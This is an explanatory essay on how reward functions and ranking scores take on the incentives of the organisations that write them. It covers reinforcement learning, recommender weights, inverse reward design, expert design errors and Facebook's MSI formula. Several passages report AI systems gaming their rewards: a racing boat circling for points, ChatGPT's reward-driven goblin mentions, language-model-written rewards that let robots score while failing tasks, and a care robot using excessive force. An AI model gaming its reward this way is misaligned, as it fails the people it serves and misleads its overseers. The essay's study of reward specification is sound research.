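# How Reward Functions Carry the Incentives of the Organisations That Write Them

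## What a reward function is and how an organisation comes to write one

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome of a task. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software acts, receives the number, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The rule defines success as whatever raises the number, so effects that don't change it have no influence on what the software learns, however much people care about them. Similar scores steer software that few engineers would call reinforcement learning, such as the systems that order posts on social media. Companies also train chatbots to increase a number that represents people's approval.

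Most people who write reward functions do so as employees. Their employer's need for revenue, competition with rivals and untested beliefs about users can each influence the reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the standard textbook on reinforcement learning spends only four paragraphs on designing a reward where no accepted measure of performance exists. Yet Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, that specifying rewards often amounts to making public policy.

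### Reward, return and target

In reinforcement learning, software called the agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward at each time step. A route-finding agent might receive −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. The agent learns to increase its return, the sum of its rewards over the whole task. The route-finder's return is minus the number of steps it takes, so the shortest route has the highest return.

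Many designers also discount later rewards, so that the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 8.1 to the return if it arrives at the third step and less than half a point if it arrives at the thirtieth. Somebody has to choose γ, and a low value makes distant consequences almost worthless to the agent. Gilbert and colleagues accordingly count the choice of time horizon, along with the choice of rewards, among the design decisions that create risks.

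Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises its expected return, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a self-driving car whose return is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers seem to rank the outcomes sensibly, but they also make a trip with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash better than staying parked, because its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. To maximise expected return, the car should set out whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, a threshold that the person who chose −50 may never have considered.

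A target, in the broad sense, is any quantity that people build a system to make as large as possible, such as an expected return, a ranking score or a training objective. In chess, the target can be what the players want, since a program can receive 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Outside games, designers usually have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. For example, clicks are a proxy for interest and test scores for learning.

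### Ranking scores

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each person sees. For every candidate item it predicts what the user would do, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds up the results. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, cite a formula from leaked TikTok documents:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(playtime) × E(playtime) + w(play) × P(play)

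P stands for the predicted probability of an action, E(playtime) for the expected viewing time, and each w for a weight, which sets how much that action counts. Machine learning models produce the predictions. Employees usually choose the weights, and according to Milli and colleagues, they use experiments, user surveys and their own judgement to do so.

The score ranks the options for a feed as the return does for an agent, and the software takes the top ones. Unlike a return, which adds up rewards over time, a score of this kind rates one item at one moment. For the score to reflect whether the user will be glad next year to have had the app, somebody has to find a way to predict that and give the prediction a weight.

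### From business goal to launched change

A hypothetical video service funded by advertising might aim to grow revenue and publicly describe that goal as helping people find videos they love. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 management essay, borrows a distinction between official and operative goals that fits here. Official goals are vague enough to offend nobody, while operative goals specify where the money will come from and which other aims will give way. The company's interest enters openly at this stage, and there is nothing sinister in that. Engagement (clicks, comments, viewing time and other use that a service can count) dominates recommendation even at the BBC. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommender systems, points out that a service with no engagement has no users, whether it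 runs on advertisements, subscriptions or donations.

The engineers who run the ranking cannot do much with the goal "grow revenue", because revenue also depends on advertisers and the time of year. They need a team goal that their own work can move within a few months, such as minutes watched per user. YouTube once pursued a billion hours of viewing a day. The goal partly serves the team's own interest, since its members will want a number they can show progress on. Problems that the number doesn't measure, such as viewers regretting an evening spent watching, are left to another team or to no one.

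Next, the goal needs a label, something the service can record repeatedly and train a model to predict. Early recommenders asked people for ratings. Most people did not bother to rate what they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, which users produce anyway. Surveys can ask about almost anything, but Partnership on AI notes that people tire of them and that some kinds of people answer more than others. Ideas such as credibility have proved hard to turn into data. Keeping costs down is also one of the organisation's interests, and a company that records clicks because they are free has decided what to value, though it may have thought it was only deciding what data to store.

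The organisation then chooses how much weight to give each action. Milli and colleagues worked out the best weights for a simplified case with one user and two producers of content. For the user, an action's weight should be proportional to how well it separates the more valuable item from the less valuable one, divided by the variance (the random error) in predicting it. Suppose a survey answer separates good videos from bad three times as well as a click does, but its prediction has six times the variance. It should then get half the weight of a click. A low weight on surveys might therefore reflect sound statistics or a wish to keep viewing time up, and an outsider who saw only the weight could not tell which. The best weights also differ between users and producers. In the same model, producers do better when actions that are hard to manipulate get more weight, because they then waste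 less effort on manipulation, but this makes no difference to the user.

Designers often set the numbers by trial and error. They train the system, look at what it does, change the target and train it again. Knox and colleagues report that 22 of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. Each change reflects the designer's sense of what looks right, usually without a record of why. Knox and colleagues warn that the practice has consequences nobody examines.

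Finally, the organisation needs a rule for deciding which changes to launch. Companies test a proposed change by giving it to a random share of users and comparing them with the rest, which is called an A/B test. Suppose the video service launches a change whenever minutes per user go up and complaints do not. After a hundred such decisions, the service will have moved towards more minutes, even if the ranking score contains no term for minutes. The launch rule is then a separate target, which managers optimise through their decisions. Gilbert and colleagues call the wider pattern "human-driven RL" (reinforcement learning). The length of the test matters for the same reason that γ does. A two-week test cannot detect that a change makes viewers quit after a year.

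An organisation's interest can also be written openly into the target. *Popularity-Aware Item Weighting for Long-Tail Recommendation* (2018) describes a ranking score that combines the user's predicted rating of an item with the preferences of the system's owner. Raising a setting called α gives the owner's preferences more weight, and anyone who can read the code can ask why α has the value it has. A company could get much the same effect by giving extra weight to whichever user action earns it money, but the code would then have no separate setting for the company's interest.

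That hidden version is an unexamined incentive, meaning an interest of the target's writers that shapes the target without anyone having treated it as a choice to be justified. Such an incentive can arise in good faith and may do no harm. Managers can also examine and approve an incentive that does damage. Examining incentives is hard even for those who want to do it. A self-driving car affects passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents, among others, and Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a target conforms to the interests of such a group.

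### Two videos

An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. A service has one slot to fill and two candidates. Of the people who see Video A, 20% click on it, and those who click watch for 2 minutes. Only 5% click on Video B, but they watch for 20 minutes. Afterwards 90% of A's viewers are glad they watched it, against 30% of B's. The expected results, for each person who sees the video on offer, are these:

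| Target | Video A | Video B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.20 | 0.05 | A |
| Minutes watched | 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 | B |
| Satisfied viewers | 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 | A |

A service that maximises clicks or satisfied viewers shows A, and one that maximises minutes shows B. The example assumes every prediction is exactly right, so the result depends only on the target chosen before learning begins, and more data or a better model would not change it.

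If the score combines clicks and minutes, somebody still has to choose how much each counts. Video A leads by 0.15 on clicks and Video B by 0.6 on minutes, so A wins only if one click counts for more than four minutes. If the service shows an advertisement for every five minutes of viewing, Video B brings in 0.2 advertisements per person and Video A 0.08. An engineer may sincerely believe that long viewing is a sign of value, and acting on that belief also earns the company more from advertising. If nobody at the company has checked the belief against what viewers say afterwards, the minutes target carries an unexamined incentive to show more advertisements.

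In the table, A leads B on both clicks and satisfaction, but the two measures agree only by luck. Suppose B's maker gives it a teasing title that raises its click rate to 20% but leaves the video unchanged. The two videos now tie on clicks. If the same share of B's viewers are satisfied as before, B satisfies 0.06 viewers per person, still a third of A's figure. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign of value to the reader. According to Partnership on AI, clickbait depends entirely on the difference between clicks and that value.

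### Three older statements of the problem

Organisational researchers described such gaps long before anyone ranked videos. Kerr's essay, first published in 1975, collects cases in which the people in charge reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. One insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", because customers complained when they received too little but rarely when they received too much.

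Goodhart's law comes from central banking. Its common version, repeated in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control events. The economist Charles Goodhart had helped to estimate a stable relationship between the amount of money in Britain, incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England used that work as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship broke down. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Goodhart called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". The relationship could have broken down without anyone cheating, because it had depended on the old rules and the banks were now competing under new ones.

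Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Where officials judged police forces by the share of crimes they solved, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed. These confessions raised the share of crimes counted as solved but made justice worse.

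All three statements concern measures that fail the people who rely on them, but Kerr also allows for measures that do not. He lists hypocrisy among the causes of bad reward systems, alongside a fascination with "objective" criteria and too much attention to whatever is easy to see. In such cases, the rewarder may have been getting the desired behaviour all along, while claiming not to want it. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, are kinder to the rewarder. They argue that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it.

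The blunder, the hypocrisy and the compromise can look the same from outside. If a video service fills people's evenings with things they regret watching, it may have picked a poor proxy for value, or a good proxy for its own revenue. It may have trusted too readily that people want whatever they watch, or assumed that a neutral measure of a good video exists. These are competing explanations of what was wrong with the target when an optimised system does harm, and they call for different remedies.

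## The view that designers mean well and specify badly

On this view, a harmful target is usually an honest mistake. The designer wants something reasonable but leaves something out or gets a number wrong when turning it into a formula. A capable system then optimises the formula as written. Much of the research on reward design starts from this assumption and offers tools that help designers specify what they want.

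The view fits best where a bad target benefits nobody. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A more recent case is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which had no obvious commercial benefit for OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of the word in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. In training the chatbot's optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had used a reward signal that was meant to flag good answers but also favoured metaphors about creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality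 and removed the signal. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

### Inverse reward design

An ordinary agent treats its reward function as the definition of success. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that an agent should instead treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They compare this to how people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

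In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a destination quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. There is no lava where she trains it, so she does not think to penalise lava. Later the robot finds some on its shortest route.

The reward for a route ξ is a weighted sum, w · φ(ξ). Here φ(ξ) counts features of the route, such as its squares of dirt and grass, and w lists how much each feature is worth. Let w* be the weights that Alice really has in mind, w̃ the weights she writes down, and M̃ the training environment. The central assumption is that Alice is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in training, judged by her true weights. This gives a likelihood:

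P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the average over the routes that the robot would take in training if it followed w̃. The number β stands for Alice's competence: she writes rewards at random if β is 0, and nearly always writes one of the best available if it is large.

Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference, from the written reward to the true one:

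P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot gave to w before seeing Alice's reward, and φ̃ is the average feature count that her reward produces in training. Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential term over all the rewards she could have written. Dividing by this sum means that a candidate gains probability only if Alice's reward scores well under that candidate compared with the others she could have written.

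Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training map offers two routes, one over six squares of dirt and the other over four squares of grass. Alice writes −1 for each square of dirt, −3 for each square of grass and nothing for lava, so the robot takes the dirt route. Suppose also that half of the rewards she could have written send the robot over dirt and half over grass, and that β is 1. If the true reward for grass is −3 a square, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12, and the chance that Alice would write a reward leading to dirt is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), which is over 99%. If the true reward for grass is −1 a square, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the chance falls to about 12%. Her reward is therefore good evidence that she dislikes grass.

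It is no evidence at all about lava. A true reward in which lava costs nothing and one in which it costs 20 a square give every training route the same value, because no training route crosses lava. The two have the same likelihood, so the robot's beliefs about lava stay where they were. Now suppose that on a new map the short route crosses two squares of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses six of dirt:

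| Route | Value if lava costs nothing | Value if lava costs 20 a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | −2 | −42 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally chooses the short route, and one that is uncertain about the true reward may do the same. If it assigns only a 5% probability to a heavy penalty for lava, the short route is worth 0.95 × −2 + 0.05 × −42 = −4 on average, which still beats the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add cautious planning as a last step. The robot draws a sample of plausible true rewards and picks the route whose worst value across the sample is highest. It takes the detour as long as the sample includes a reward that penalises lava heavily.

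The tests used simulated maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass in training, with 5% lava added afterwards. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward, even when they received only 50 noisy measurements of each square and had no purpose-built lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or destination, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the destination.

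A robot cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot's uncertainty will be better used to ask the designer questions. Later researchers have looked for ways to get more information from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants wrote a separate reward for each of several maps, and the researchers inferred a range of possible true rewards from the whole set. The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for situations in which the current reward goes wrong, so that the designer can correct it. In one, a self-driving car crashed on a road that looked easy, with only two other vehicles. With simulated designers, the search worked better than choosing situations at random or by how difficult they looked.

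### What happens to the things a target omits

Alice forgot about lava, but designers also leave out things they know matter, because they can't measure them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what optimisation does to those things.

In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The system maximises a fixed target that includes only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. The target rises with each attribute it includes. Resources are limited, so past some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

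Their first theorem is that if such a system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the target is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the target includes. The target's value would then rise, so the system would not yet be in a final state.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be fairly high. The second theorem covers the cases where it isn't. Optimising any incomplete target will eventually push the person's overall utility below any given level if two conditions hold. At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor, and the set of states that are both feasible and acceptable must be compact. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. The usual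 diminishing returns and rising costs are enough to ensure this if the attributes contribute independently to value and cost, and if the cost of raising an attribute never shrinks towards zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a recommender system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the four squared values at 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the target contains only revenue and engagement quality. A chronological feed might start with values of 2, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 18, while the best possible feed has 5 of each, a total of 20. Maximising the target gives about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 0 for diversity and well-being, a total of 14.1. The total may well rise at first, as the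 system uses spare capacity and corrects a shortage of revenue, so a company that checked early could conclude that the target was working.

The theorem does not establish how soon the decline comes, and a weak optimiser may never reach it. It also does not apply when designers keep revising the target, which is one of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. At each revision, the designer should include the attributes that currently matter most to the designer relative to the resources those attributes use. Overall utility will then rise until the next revision, as long as the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the designer can react. The other remedy is to stop the system from affecting anything the target omits, which is hard when nobody has a full list of those things.

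### How experts go wrong

Research on real designers supports the idea that reward functions are hard to specify. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In nine cases, they could work out how the reward function would score a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher score.

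They then calculated, for each of the nine reward functions, how often a car could crash before it would score better by staying parked. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score better by driving. One of the nine was written for a racing game and should not be judged by this comparison. A technical argument for leniency is that a car heavily penalised for crashing early in training may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves.

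At least 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded a style of driving instead of its results. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. The researchers had no reason to want crashes.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how experts handled a much simpler problem. They asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for an agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

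Sixteen of the 30 experts wrote a reward that failed for at least some positions of the food and water. The most common cause was that experts rated each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up. In all, 83% of the experts did this. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Under that reward, the agent's best plan was to stand at the water and drink forever.

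Trial and error did not reliably lead them to the best reward they had tried. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least for easy layouts, 15 had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. Part of the difficulty is that a reward's success depends on settings unrelated to what the designer wants. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and found almost no correlation between the rewards' rankings under two different discount factors. One reward led to an average score between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8.

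If the trouble is error, better tools should reduce it, and there is some evidence that they do. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how far a reward function agrees with a person about which of two outcomes is better:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function rates as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person rates as equal. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The earlier driving example has four options (a safe trip, a parked car, a crash, and a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash), which make six pairs. Most people's ranking would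 differ from the reward function's on only one pair, since they would rather stay parked than take the gamble. The coefficient is then (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Designers can find the problem this way without training a car.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made rewards for the food and water task. The practitioners picked the better one 65% of the time unaided and 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Rewards from the six who saw the coefficient led to a landing on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, against 20% for the five who did not. The size of the gain is very uncertain with groups this small, and even the practitioners who saw the coefficient adjusted their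 weights 44 times on average.

Another option is to have language models write the rewards. In these systems, a model writes several reward functions, trains an agent on each, and revises them based on the results. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), rewards written by language models typically far outperform those written by humans. However, *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that, across 20 robot manipulation tasks, 10.4% of the rewards from one such system and 4.7% from another still let the robot score highly while failing the task.

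Even with automation, someone still has to define a good result. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Nine of 67 simulated humanoids earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the two human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. The benchmark's designers had not accounted for how a person would expect a robot to walk. The study is small, with only two raters, but few people would dispute that 3,000 newtons is too much force.

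### When the values are right and the result is worse

A designer can even know exactly what matters, write it into the target correctly, and get less of it. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studied software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case is far worse than raising a false alarm, say 99 times worse. The obvious approach is to train the software with a loss function (a target that training tries to minimise) in which pneumonia cases count 99 times as much as others. The alternative is to train it without weighting, so that it learns to give plain probabilities, and to apply the factor of 99 to them afterwards.

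Autor and colleagues compared the two approaches by their weighted loss, a measure that ought to favour the software trained on it. Over five runs, the average loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with weighting afterwards, about 7% lower. The advantage of weighting afterwards was 27% when they gave extra weight to cats in a standard set of photographs, but only 1.4% for another lung condition. The quality of the final decisions improved less, by about 6% for pneumonia and, on average, not at all for two of the other chest conditions.

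Their explanation is that a loss function gives the software two incentives at once, one for what to answer and the other for what to learn. If q is the probability of pneumonia that the X-ray supports, the best answer under weighted training is

p = 99q / (99q + (1 − q))

The best answer is already 92% when q is 10%, and it rises to only 99.9% when q is 90%. The software can therefore do nearly as well by answering "probably pneumonia" to everything as by learning to tell a 10% case from a 90% case. The weighting correctly makes the software cautious, but it also removes much of the benefit of looking closely at the X-ray. Autor and colleagues concede that weighted training might still be better where the early learning is very easy.

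This strongly supports the view that specification is a technical problem, because the designer's priorities and arithmetic were both right and no interest distorted either.

### Whose wishes the method recovers

All of this work measures success by the designer's wishes, or by wishes the designer has adopted from someone else. Autor and colleagues note that the engineer's preferences could be those of the doctors who use the software, the hospital that buys it or the company that employs the engineer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise let the person in their model be a user, a designer or a company. Although the mathematics is the same in each case, the consequences for everyone else differ.

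In the original example of the recommender with four values, the designer cares about community well-being as much as advertising revenue. If the company instead cared only about revenue and engagement, the target would omit nothing that its writers value. The system would still end with 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for diversity and well-being, and by the company's standards no better outcome would be possible. Users would be as badly off as before, but there would be no misspecification to correct.

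Inverse reward design has the same limitation, as the two videos from the earlier example show. A target of minutes watched selects Video B, which brings in 0.2 advertisements and 0.015 satisfied viewers per person. Video A would have brought in 0.08 advertisements and 0.18 satisfied viewers. A system could use the company's minutes target to infer whether the company wants advertisements shown or viewers satisfied. If one advertisement and one satisfied viewer are equally valuable, half of the possible targets select each video, and β is 10, the likelihood of a target that selects Video B is about 77% under the advertisement explanation and 16% under the satisfaction explanation. A system that initially treated the two explanations as equally likely would end up 83% confident that the company wants advertisements.

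The inference is sound, and a system that acted on it would serve the company better than one that maximised minutes. It could stop recommending long videos that carry no advertisements. Users might benefit while the system remained unsure, because a cautious system would look for videos that did reasonably well on both counts. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the system to ask the designer when it is unsure, and a company that wants advertising revenue would say so. The alignment coefficient also depends on who ranks the outcomes, who could be a viewer or an advertising manager.

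Another problem is that the likelihood formula treats a designer's departures from the best reward as noise. Comparing the rewards of a hundred designers will cancel out most of their mistakes if those mistakes are independent. But if all hundred lean towards revenue because they work for the same company, more rewards will only make the system more confident in the wrong answer about what users want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of error is simple, and leave systematic bias to later work.

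Bias does not prove self-interest, however. In the study by Booth and colleagues, the experts who rated situations one at a time were nearly all biased in the same direction, and nobody profited. Honest error and self-interest may differ in which mistakes go uncorrected. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, and the company had good reason to fix them. A mistake that increases revenue doesn't prompt the same concern. If a company corrects the errors that cost it money and overlooks the profitable ones, its targets will come to favour it even if every error began innocently. The studies of experts can't detect this process, because their subjects had nothing to sell.

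Holders of the view can fairly reply that they never claimed to settle whose wishes a system should serve, which is a question for companies, voters and courts. Once that is settled, the technical problem remains, and it would be as hard for a public regulator or a users' cooperative as for an advertising company. More than half of the experts failed even with just four numbers to choose and a bonus for getting them right. Anyone who replaced a company's interests with the public's but wrote the target carelessly could do as much harm as before.

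They could also include the company's interest in the model of error. Let v be the weights that would suit the company and λ how strongly those weights influence the written reward. The likelihood of a written reward would then depend on w* + λv instead of w* alone, and the system could in principle subtract λv. But the written reward is evidence only about the sum. As with the minutes target, a sincere belief about viewers and a wish to sell advertising can lead to the same weights. To tell the two apart, the system would need evidence about what users want that does not come from the company's target.

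## The view that targets serve the organisations that write them

On this view, a target that harms users may be just what the organisation behind it needs. A company pays for the engineers, data and computers, and over the years it keeps the targets that help it and replaces the rest, so harmful targets can survive without anyone intending harm.

Most of the evidence concerns Facebook and YouTube, whose internal goals have become public through leaks, news reports and lawsuits. The reasoning is older and comes from economists who studied how employers pay people.

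### Paying people for what is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. They argue that most jobs have several parts, and employers can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores, the teachers have a reason to cheat and to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the test leaves out. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

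In the model, a worker earns

w = αx + β

where x is measured performance, α is the bonus for each unit of it, and β is a fixed wage. One example is a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes. The builder is content to work up to a certain number of hours, say ten, and doesn't mind how he divides them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the job is worth $100 × √(hours spent on care × hours spent on speed). For a fixed wage, the builder will agree to spend five hours on each, which makes the job worth $500. If the homeowner adds a bonus of even $1 for each hour spent on speed, he will spend all his time on speed, and the job will be worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus in such a case is zero.

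The result is so extreme because the builder has no preference between the tasks and a careless job has no value at all. In milder cases some bonus is worth paying. If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus for the measured task is

α = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and d is 0.5, the employer should pay a bonus of 6 per unit of measured work, because each unit is worth 10 but displaces unmeasured work worth 4.

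Both values are what the work is worth to the employer, and the model counts only the gains of the employer and the worker. Suppose that the unmeasured work is worth 8 if customers' interests count, but only 2 to the company, because customers seldom notice when it is missing. The company's best bonus is then 9, while the best bonus for everyone together is still 6. Customers lose even though the company has specified its bonus correctly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) retells the case of a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which tempts them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. How much this troubles the owner will depend on how often customers find out.

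Firms do seem to hold back on bonuses when workers pursuing them would neglect something the firm owns. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains. Franchisees, who gain or lose from the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties. Managers of very similar restaurants owned by the chain typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this is probably because such a bonus would lead managers to pursue sales at the expense of the chain's property.

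Unlike the builder, software takes no care of its own accord. It has no equivalent of a fixed wage, and halving every weight in a ranking score leaves the order of the posts unchanged. A designer can only lower the reward for what is easy to measure relative to the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could give it, because they cannot reliably reward considerate driving. They add that designers should sometimes leave out an easily measured outcome altogether. A company that sells advertising will find this hard to do if the outcome is viewing time.

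### Gaps left on purpose

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue more broadly that a reward function resembles a contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, and nobody can write one. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 seems complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The two argue that misspecified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

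Some gaps in contracts have innocent causes, such as limited foresight and the cost of drafting. But people also leave gaps deliberately, and may do so because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or trust a court to settle whatever comes up. A party that knows about a missing case may keep quiet because raising it would reveal information that weakens its position.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that this last reason applies as directly to AI, since designers don't bargain with their machines. Their example of a deliberate gap is harmless. Designers sometimes withhold information about which setting the training data came from, so that the network learns things that also hold in other settings.

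However, companies do bargain with users, advertisers and regulators. A service that suspects its feed makes some teenagers unhappy would have to measure that unhappiness before including it in the target, and the measurements could later appear in court. The company therefore has a motive to leave unhappiness out of the target, and its engineers might honestly report that no suitable data exist.

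Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw one remedy from economics, to "sell the firm to the agent". A worker who owns the business gains from everything that makes it more valuable, including the parts that no contract mentions. For Facebook's feed, this would mean giving the software the broad set of values that Facebook cares about because users, advertisers and others do. They suggest that software for tagging photographs might be rewarded for the size of the network, advertising revenue and success in keeping employees, and penalised for bad publicity. When Google's software tagged black people as gorillas, it probably did damage on all these counts.

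A feed that "owned" Facebook would serve the company's interests better, so the remedy works to the extent that harm to users also harms the company. The target would still leave out harm that users don't notice or that falls on people who never use the service.

### Facebook's formula for meaningful interaction

The best-documented target in social media is Facebook's measure of "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021.

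During 2017, Facebook's users commented on, liked and reshared posts less than before. Original posts, such as a few lines about the death of a dog, had been declining for years. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal memos that the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Its data scientists were never certain why the numbers had fallen, but they suspected that video and other professional content had crowded out posts from friends.

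In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that this was better for people's well-being than passively watching videos. He presented the change as a sacrifice, predicting that time on Facebook and some measures of engagement would fall. Internally, employees also discussed the business reason. In a training video, one mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

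Employees put the first version of the formula together in just over a month. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it gave these points for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

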